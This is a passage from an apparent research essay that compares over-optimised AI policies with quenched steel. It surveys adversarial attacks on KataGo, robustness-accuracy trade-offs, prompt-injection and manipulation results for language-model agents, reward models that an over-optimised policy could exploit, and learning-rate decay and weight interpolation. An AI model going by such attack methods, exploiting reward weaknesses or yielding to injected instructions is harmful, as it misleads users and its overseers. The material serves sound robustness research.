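e(π) = ½ Σ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)].

The sum covers both players. The bracket is how much player i could gain on average by switching to the best reply π′ᵢ while the other player's strategy π₋ᵢ stays the same. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always pick rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1 (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1). If both pick at random, it is 0. Yet always picking rock averages 0.7 a round against opponents who choose scissors 80% of the time and split the rest evenly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can give high scores to brittle players.

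### A Go program that loses to a weak player

Strong performance should be most likely to protect against attack in Go, where opponents are always trying to win and the best programs are far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play). It chooses moves by combining a neural network's predictions with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

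The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its parameters, and it could make only legal moves. It trained against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker exploited the way KataGo ended games, and a hand-written rule stopped it completely. (The rule also created a new weakness, because it made KataGo move in some positions where passing was better.) Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the patched program. It beat the original program too:

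| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions per move made KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount of search made it safe from the attacker. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

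The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of such a game, and often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

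### Defences that stopped only the old attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring-shaped positions. Training on attacks like this is called adversarial training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, to find out whether the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

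| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91%, by a method without rings |
| Ring-shaped positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

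Adversarial training worked well against the attacks it covered, and the December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to Wang and colleagues' original attacker. But new attackers found variations on the ring so slight that humans would find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

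The vision transformer also lost, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play rather than the network's design. A program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions that expose its mistakes. Training against more varied opponents seems to help, but not enough to prevent exploitation. In another two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained by two-player methods, including methods that keep a population of opponents, were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained alone. A newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

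### Whether optimisation caused the weakness

The Go experiments show that optimisation failed to remove a weakness, but the third premise requires that optimisation created it. An untrained Go program loses to any competent opponent, so KataGo had no early resistance to attack that training could have destroyed.

An intermediate version of the policy could still have been harder to exploit than the final one, in which case later training did harm. Wang and colleagues' tests on older versions don't settle this. An attack that beat the final version also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a very early one. An attack tuned to the very early version worked poorly on both later ones, so versions from different stages of training seem to have different weak spots. A fairer test would use a new attacker against each version, with the same amount of computation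 each time, and compare the win rates.

Tseng and colleagues point out that playing Go well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, since a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. They cite concurrent work in which a network combining convolutional and transformer parts played better than a convolutional network of similar size and also resisted the ring attack better, though not completely.

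### Accuracy built from weak clues

In some tasks, higher accuracy necessarily reduces resistance to attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for a simple task in which a classifier has to tell two classes apart. Each input has one strong feature, which points to the correct class with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature varies randomly around a mean of η for one class and −η for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

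Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature identifies the class only 51% of the time. But the random variation mostly cancels out in the average of all 10,000, which identifies the class 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak ones. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time, although each shift is tiny compared with a feature's ordinary variation.

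The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under such an attack is at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate can score at most 76% under attack. The cap falls to 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate, and to 1.9% for one that is 99.9% accurate.

The cap exists because attacked inputs look exactly like certain ordinary ones. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, while the strong feature still points to the right class 95% of the time. An ordinary input from the other class looks the same when its strong feature is misleading, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misjudge at most a fifth of those ordinary inputs. It can't distinguish them from the attacked inputs that look the same, and because the two groups belong to opposite classes,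 it gets an attacked input right only by giving the answer that is wrong for the ordinary one. It therefore gets at most a fifth of those attacked inputs right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

This is much closer to quenched steel than the Go result is. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, it has to rely on the weak features, which also makes it vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where adding weakly predictive features raised accuracy but lowered resistance to attack.

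### Whether real images force the same choice

The theorem assumes that an attacker can make one class look like the other. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, by its definition, the inputs this attack produces are not proper adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues asked whether real image classes are close enough for the problem to arise. In four datasets, they measured the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes, defining distance as the largest difference at any one pixel. They left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

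| Dataset | Usual limit on an attacker's change | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can withstand any change smaller than r by assigning each picture to the nearest class. The altered picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The margin is smallest for the house numbers, where r is 0.047, still above the attacker's limit of 0.031. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the classes overlap.

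Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. It needs the distance to every possible member of a class, and a training set contains only some of them. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a method called TRADES, which discourages sharp changes in the network's output, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 48.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.8% to 84.5%. So developers using these methods did face a trade-off, even if it is avoidable in principle.

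But adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised both TRADES scores, to 52.3% under attack and 84.7% on ordinary pictures. On handwritten digits, TRADES raised one network's accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7% and slightly raised its ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between the two comes from current training methods. Their evidence supports this for small changes to pixels, which are only one kind of attack.

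### Larger models and longer reasoning

If the conflict isn't inherent, larger models might avoid it. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that average attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, the average includes random disturbances and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn pictures, so it partly measures tolerance for unfamiliar inputs, which may improve more easily than resistance to an attacker.

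Whether larger language models resist attack better depends on the task. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters as classifiers, then attacked them by adding a short string of text to each input. On film reviews, the attack overturned nearly all of the smallest model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

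In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than small models to reach the same resistance, but more computation. Canale (2026) reanalysed these data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much, which is a smaller share of the computation used in its initial training. Attackers can also use more computation, and when Howe and colleagues doubled it for both attacker and defender, attack success rose.

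The benefit of size also depends on the attack method. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much an attacker gained per unit of computation. From the smallest model to the largest, that gain fell by a factor of 19.7 for one attack and only 2.6 for another.

Language models can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer, as KataGo does by searching further. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many attacks on two OpenAI models towards zero, with important exceptions. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated shop built to steer them away from the best purchase. The newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high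 effort. The older GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort, but no further at high effort.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and co-authors, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but found that it makes them less robust when attackers can see the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain more from it.

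### Rankings that change with the test

Different robustness tests often rank the same models differently. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on tasks from two benchmarks, introducing non-adversarial faults such as missing instructions or wrong descriptions of software tools. Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share of its score on the first benchmark, which covers banking, consulting and law, but ranked sixth on the second, which covers work across software applications. Claude Opus 5 ranked sixth and then first. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

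The ranking of models by robustness can also depend on the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted a sentence succeeded more often as model size increased. An over-optimised policy could exploit such weaknesses without a human attacker.

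A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack, and testing resistance directly is better. In a public competition, people hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.31 between the models' scores on a science test and the attackers' success. That correlation could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also reports little or no consistent link between capability and resistance.

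A model can be fairly accurate yet have no resistance to a simple form of pressure. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B answered 68.5% of questions correctly but changed all of those answers when given an explicit wrong suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95.3% correctly and resisted wrong suggestions 95.3% of the time.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) measured both how accurate models were on imperfect inputs and how fast their accuracy fell as the inputs got worse, after allowing for their starting accuracy. More accurate models tended to stay ahead, but several of them also lost accuracy faster. Those models look brittle by their rate of decline, but someone who had to use one on imperfect inputs would care more about how accurate it still was.

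## Cooling in steel and cooling in training

Steel becomes brittle when it cools too fast. Training has an analogue of cooling, but in computation a fast quench gives a poor solution, and reaching a highly optimised one requires slow cooling. So even if an over-optimised policy is brittle like quenched steel, its brittleness would have a different cause.

### Simulated annealing

In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi turned the slow cooling of materials into a search method, simulated annealing. The method treats whatever the user wants to minimise, such as the length of a delivery route, as an energy E. At each step the program proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy by ΔE with probability

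exp(−ΔE/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. The program starts with a high T and gradually lowers it.

Suppose there are only three positions in a row: a shallow valley with energy 1, a ridge with energy 3, and a deep valley with energy 0, which is the best solution. The search has to accept a climb of 2 to leave the shallow valley and a climb of 3 to leave the deep one.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting the climb from the shallow valley | Chance of accepting the climb from the deep valley | Long-run time in the deep valley, relative to the shallow one |
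|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 22% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 7.4 times |
| 0.2 | 0.0045% | 0.00003% | 148 times |

At a temperature of 2, the search moves freely but spends only slightly more time in the deep valley than in the shallow one. At 0.2, it would spend much more time in the deep valley in the long run, but a search that starts in the shallow one takes about 22,000 tries, on average, to climb out once.

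A quench drops the temperature almost to zero at once. If many searches are moving among all three positions when it happens, half of them get stuck in the shallow valley. Slow cooling lets them keep crossing the ridge while the deep valley becomes more likely. If they stay in equilibrium down to a temperature of 0.5 and then freeze, about 88% finish in the deep valley, rising to over 99% if they stay in equilibrium down to 0.2.

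The cooling has to be very slow to guarantee the best solution. Gripon, Löwe and Vermet (2020), in *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing*, give the standard form of a good schedule, which is equivalent to

T = m/ln(1 + Ct),

where t is the number of steps, C is a constant and m is roughly the highest climb that any search needs to make to reach a best solution. In the example m is 2. With C = 1, the temperature reaches 0.5 after 54 steps, 0.2 after 22,000 and 0.1 after 485 million. Practical searches therefore cool faster than this and accept some risk of a worse result.

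### How far the learning rate is a temperature

Neural networks usually learn by following the gradient instead of testing random proposals. The gradient is the slope of the training loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to each parameter. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient and moves every parameter a little way downhill. A parameter θ with slope g becomes θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

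Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, a practice called learning-rate decay or annealing. Some lower it along a cosine curve over almost the whole run. Others hold it constant for most of the run and lower it near the end.

The learning rate resembles a temperature because each step is noisy. The program estimates the slope from a small random sample of the training data, so the estimate contains an error. Suppose the loss in a valley is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and the error in the slope has a fixed variance s². If the learning rate η is small, the parameter θ ends up jittering around the bottom with a variance of about ηs²/2h. A particle at temperature T in the same valley would jitter with a variance of T/h, so in this simple case the learning rate acts as a temperature of ηs²/2. Halving the rate halves the temperature, and the parameters settle closer to the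 bottom.

The match is much worse when training has to get from one valley to another. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, counted noise as a temperature only if it was equally strong in every direction and did not depend on the network's current state. Dong tested six ordinary training settings in small networks, including the learning rate and the size of the data sample, and none met these conditions. The sampling noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had learned the task and networks that hadn't. A higher learning rate changed the speed of training but gave no net help in crossing barriers.

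Simulated annealing at zero temperature still accepts every downhill move, but a network with a learning rate of zero stops learning.

### The reversal

Slow cooling takes steel towards its stable state and a simulated annealing search towards its lowest energy. Energy in the search measures how bad a solution is, so a slowly cooled search for a delivery route finds the best one. Slowly cooled steel, however, is too soft to make a useful file. A file's energy doesn't measure how well it cuts, and the file is hard partly because its strained crystal stores energy that slow cooling would have released.

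A strongly optimised policy has a low training loss, so in terms of energy it corresponds to slowly cooled steel rather than quenched steel. It may still be some way from the minimum loss. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining (a language model's long initial training on general text) rarely converges when the text comes from the whole web. But further optimisation normally brings the policy closer to the minimum, whereas a harder quench leaves steel further from equilibrium.

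A defender of the comparison could reply that only the outcome has to match. A policy that gained performance and lost tolerance would be like quenched steel in the way that matters to its users, however it got there. By Bartha's standard for analogies, this is a fair reply about the trade-off. Carlson and Doyle's forest model shows such a trade-off without anything like a quench.

The reply gives no reason to think a policy can be tempered. Tempering works because quenched steel is far from its stable state, whereas a policy near the minimum of its training loss can lower that loss only a little further. Random changes to its parameters will usually raise the loss, and more training of the same kind will push the policy further in the same direction.

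Treating a different loss as the energy helps the analogy only a little. An over-optimised policy could be near the minimum of its training loss but far above the minimum of a loss averaged over all the inputs it will ever meet, and in that sense it would be out of equilibrium. But training steps follow the slope of whichever loss the developer supplies, so raising the learning rate won't move the policy towards the minimum of the broader loss. The developer has to bring in other data or another objective.

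### Training that makes weights easier to disturb

Cooling in training has one effect that looks like embrittlement. It can make later changes to a model's weights (its parameters) more damaging.

Springer and colleagues noticed the problem in OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They took copies from two points in its pretraining, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and fine-tuned both to follow instructions. The copy with more pretraining was better before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored about 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

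The two copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later copy had also cooled further. To remove this difference, the researchers trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of further training, so models trained for longer did worse after the noise was added.

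Their simplified theory shows how this can happen. A network with two layers of d-by-d weights learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. If noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs every weight, learning a further feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by

σ(2dγ² − σ).

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise in the weights, learning the weaker feature would have lowered the loss by 0.09. Late in training only weak features remain to be learned, and learning each one adds more loss through noise than it removes.

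The amount of training may matter less than the cooling at the end. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so rounding shifts nearly every weight slightly. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from this rounding stayed almost level through about 10 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. The damage rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, while the unrounded model's loss improved.

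Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at different points, between 12 and 100 billion tokens. After the decay, rounding did about the same damage in every case. When they used a cosine schedule instead, the damage grew with the length of the run, as earlier researchers had found. Springer and colleagues also trained their small models on a cosine schedule, in which a longer run has a longer decay, so their experiments can't fully separate the effects of the two.

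Fine-tuning results are similar. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 from different stages of pretraining and measured how much general ability each lost. The loss of ability rose sharply at the stage where the learning rate had started to fall. They describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't run the pretraining themselves with and without learning-rate decay.

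Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did make that comparison. They pretrained some models at a constant learning rate and others with six kinds of decay, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. The table shows how far the constant-rate model's average benchmark score was above or below the best score with decay.

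| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

The gains after fine-tuning are small, but they appear at both sizes and with much longer training. Decay improved the original model but made it perform worse after its weights were changed. This is one of the training results closest to steel's trade-off between hardness and toughness, because a single change in treatment causes both the gain and the loss.

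### Sharp and flat minima

The usual explanation is that decay lets training settle in a sharper minimum, a steeper valley in the loss. In a valley with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each training step at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, every step lands further from the bottom than the last, so training can't stay in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that limit from 20 to 200, so training can settle in much steeper valleys.

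In many networks the curvature rises during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved the same for large language models, which use more complicated training rules, but their measurements fit the idea. They added random noise to the weights of SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, and calculated the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the noise. The divergence stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Yano and colleagues estimated that their models trained with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as those trained without it.

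A steep valley makes a given change of weights more harmful. According to Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, the rise in the original loss after a small change is approximately

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

The damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance the weights move. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature mattered more in their models trained with lower learning rates, where rounding moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more.

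Quick cooling makes steel brittle, so if a sharp minimum were the counterpart of martensite, a shorter learning-rate decay should make a model more fragile. Watts and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the length of the decay in models with 60 million parameters. A decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but a decay over the last 5%, the quickest they tried, gave the best balance between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. The quicker decay therefore left the model less optimised and less fragile.

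Developers can also avoid much of the sharpness without giving up decay. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation, so Watts and colleagues applied it only to a late stage of training in OLMo-2-1B. The model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary method. It then lost 31% less of its general ability when fine-tuned on maths and 40% less when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Fine-tuning on music data showed no such benefit.

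The idea that a good solution should have other good solutions near it also appears in work on simulated annealing. Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed that, in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, robust solutions lie in regions with many other good solutions, while isolated ones perform poorly on new data. Their method runs several searches at once and pulls them towards each other. Gripon and colleagues, who analysed the method, call the link to performance on new data "at least plausible".

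### Changed weights and changed inputs

These experiments measure the damage done by changing the model itself. A moved camera or a reworded instruction changes only the model's input, so none of these experiments shows that a model has become worse at handling unfamiliar inputs.

One network can be much more sensitive than another to changes in its parameters without being any more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Take a tiny network that should return its input unchanged, and does so by multiplying it by a and then by b. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give the right answer for every possible input. Adding 0.1 to b makes the first network multiply its input by 1.1 and the second by 2, so the second network's error is ten times as large and its squared error a hundred times as large. The second network is in a much sharper valley, but before the change it handled unfamiliar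 inputs just as well as the first. Watts and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that sharpness depends on how a network's parameters express its function.

Researchers still disagree about how well sharpness predicts a real network's performance on new data. Fragile weights have a clearer, indirect link to failure on inputs. If a developer fine-tunes a sharp model and the weight changes damage abilities outside the new task, the model will fail when a user needs one of those abilities. This harm comes from the fine-tuning, not from the cooling alone.

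Giving a policy an unfamiliar input is something like putting an unexpected load on steel, while fine-tuning or quantising it is like altering the steel itself. Quenched steel breaks under load without any change to its structure. The overtraining results are therefore not evidence that optimisation makes a policy brittle in the way quenched steel is.

### A metallurgist's diagram for training

Dong borrows from metallurgy more directly. A time-temperature-transformation diagram shows how long steel has to stay at each temperature before its austenite changes into another structure. This time is shortest at an intermediate temperature, known as the nose, because hotter steel has little tendency to change and the atoms in colder steel hardly move. To form martensite throughout, a quench has to cool the steel past the nose before other structures form.

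Dong proposes a similar account of circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that do a job only when all of them work. The rate at which a circuit forms is

J = Nνσe^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is how often attempts occur during training, and σ is how strongly the training data favour the circuit. K is the number of missing parts, β sets how much each missing part slows formation, and D is how fast the circuit breaks up. In the Pythia family of open models, β was about 0.23, so each further missing part slowed formation by about a fifth. In an artificial task that gave no credit for partial solutions, one more part multiplied the wait by at least 11. All of Dong's evidence comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the results on real language models cover only two families.

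No ordinary setting passed the test for a temperature, so Dong supplied one by adding equal random noise to all the weights at every step. In small test networks, three-part circuits formed 23 to 41% faster at a moderate noise level than without noise, which gives the diagram its nose. Two-part circuits formed fastest without noise. However, Dong also found that networks given one of the artificial tasks with three or more parts had learned a shortcut that needed only two. If the noise experiments used that task, their part counts are doubtful.

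In another experiment, training on ordinary text left a model less able to learn a new skill. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters normally took about 500 steps to learn to continue repeated sequences, once its training data contained enough of them. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text, it failed to learn this in a further 4,400 steps, although its loss had fallen smoothly throughout. Dong traced the failure to the model's attention heads, which select the earlier words to use and had become committed to other patterns. Resetting only the weights that make this selection restored the ability to learn in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy restored it in none. A model can apparently become harder to teach while its weights become easier to disturb, as they did in the overtraining experiments. Steel has no obvious equivalent of this combination.

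Dong also tried something close to a quench by suddenly removing noise from training. Enough noise had held circuits in a half-formed state, and removing it should have let them finish forming. In 16 runs with real text, removing the noise alone restored no circuits. The noise had inflated the weights to between 5 and 24 times their healthy size, and the sudden removal froze this disorder in place. When Dong also scaled the attention weights back to a healthy size without changing their direction, the circuits recovered in all six runs.

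This resembles simulated annealing, where a quench traps the search in a poor state, more closely than it resembles the heat treatment of steel. The injected noise caused the damage, so the experiment doesn't show what strong optimisation does to a policy. The repair also depended on knowing which weights had gone wrong, whereas a toolmaker tempers a file by heating the whole piece and doesn't need to find the strained parts of the crystal.

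## What in AI training resembles tempering, and what has no counterpart

Weight interpolation treats a whole model at once, as a furnace heats a whole file. A developer saves the model's parameters before fine-tuning (θ₀) and after it (θ₁), then mixes them one by one:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. Mixing the weights involves no training, and the new model takes no more compute to run than the original.

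A remedy should count as tempering only if it restores some of the tolerance lost in training and keeps most of the performance gained. Interpolation has the best record on both, though that record is mostly with image classifiers.

### Mixing a model with its earlier self

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training by checking which caption fits each picture best. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, adjusting every parameter in one version and only the last layer in another. They then tested both versions on ImageNet and on five shifted sets, which included sketches, sculptures and paintings of the same kinds of object.

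| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Every parameter fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Half-and-half mixture of that model and the original | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Half-and-half mixture of that model and the original | 83.7% | 75.9% |

The second row is good evidence that training on a narrow task lowers performance on other inputs. Unlike the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues compared, CLIP could already do the task before fine-tuning, so the fall from 73.4% to 68.6% is a real loss. The change varied by test set. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified, but rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on a set that closely reproduces ImageNet.

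Mixing the models recovered more than had been lost. The mixture with every parameter fine-tuned beat both of the models it was made from on both measures. The mixture with only the last layer fine-tuned lost 1.5 points on ImageNet and gained 3.3 on the shifted sets, which is the trade-off people usually expect from tempering.

In the last-layer case, mixing the weights has exactly the same effect as averaging the two models' scores for each category. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a lemon 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the mixture correctly picks "lemon". On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model is usually more confident, so its scores decide the mixture's answer. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on most of the shifted sets they tested, while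 the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

Tempering has no counterpart to interpolating between a model's original and optimised parameters. A toolmaker can't average a quenched file with the soft bar it came from, and doesn't need to in order to temper it. A developer who has lost the original parameters can't interpolate.

Mixing also helped a network called BASIC-L, where the half-and-half mixture scored over 7 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the shifted sets and 0.4 points higher on ImageNet. On six further kinds of shift, including satellite images from other regions and later years, mixing raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and never lowered its accuracy on familiar images by more than 0.3 points.

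### The same treatment for language models

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tried interpolation on models that had lost variety. They fine-tuned two small language models on worked solutions to maths problems, with ten passes through the data. The success rate on a single attempt kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 4 or 32 attempts succeeded peaked much earlier and then fell. By the end, the larger model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem, not merely on a single answer.

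They then mixed the final model with the checkpoint from the end of the first pass. In suitable proportions, the mixture did better than the final model on a single attempt and better than the early checkpoint over many attempts. When a reward model or a majority vote picked the answer from several attempts, the mixture scored 5 to 7% better than the final model on a set of harder maths problems.

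Mixing checkpoints restored variety on familiar kinds of problem, which isn't the same as tolerance for unfamiliar ones. One of their tests comes a little closer to measuring that tolerance. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a general collection of maths, science and coding questions and tested it on a maths competition. Mixing the final model with a checkpoint from the third of five passes again improved both scores. But there was less damage to repair, because the rise in success over many attempts had only slowed, not reversed.

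Language models also have a setting called temperature (T). Before the model picks each word, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, odds of 90% to 10% become 75% to 25%. Dang and colleagues found that a high temperature restores variety but lowers accuracy at a single attempt. This trade-off is closer to textbook tempering than the one interpolation makes. But changing T doesn't alter the model, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the user sets T back to 1, whereas tempered steel stays softer after it cools.

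Interpolation may help less with models trained by reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that one direction of change in each parameter matrix accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that training follows this direction in a nearly straight line. The 2026 version extends the finding to 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Its method extrapolates from a short early stretch of training and keeps more than 96% of the final reasoning performance.

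If the path is that straight, a mixture of the first and last models lies close to an earlier checkpoint, so mixing would achieve little that stopping earlier wouldn't. This is only an inference from the shape of the path, since the measurements concern reasoning scores and not tolerance. For policies trained on a proxy, Wolf and colleagues found that interpolation helped on average but did not fix the runs that most needed improvement.

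### Penalties and early stopping as a gentler quench

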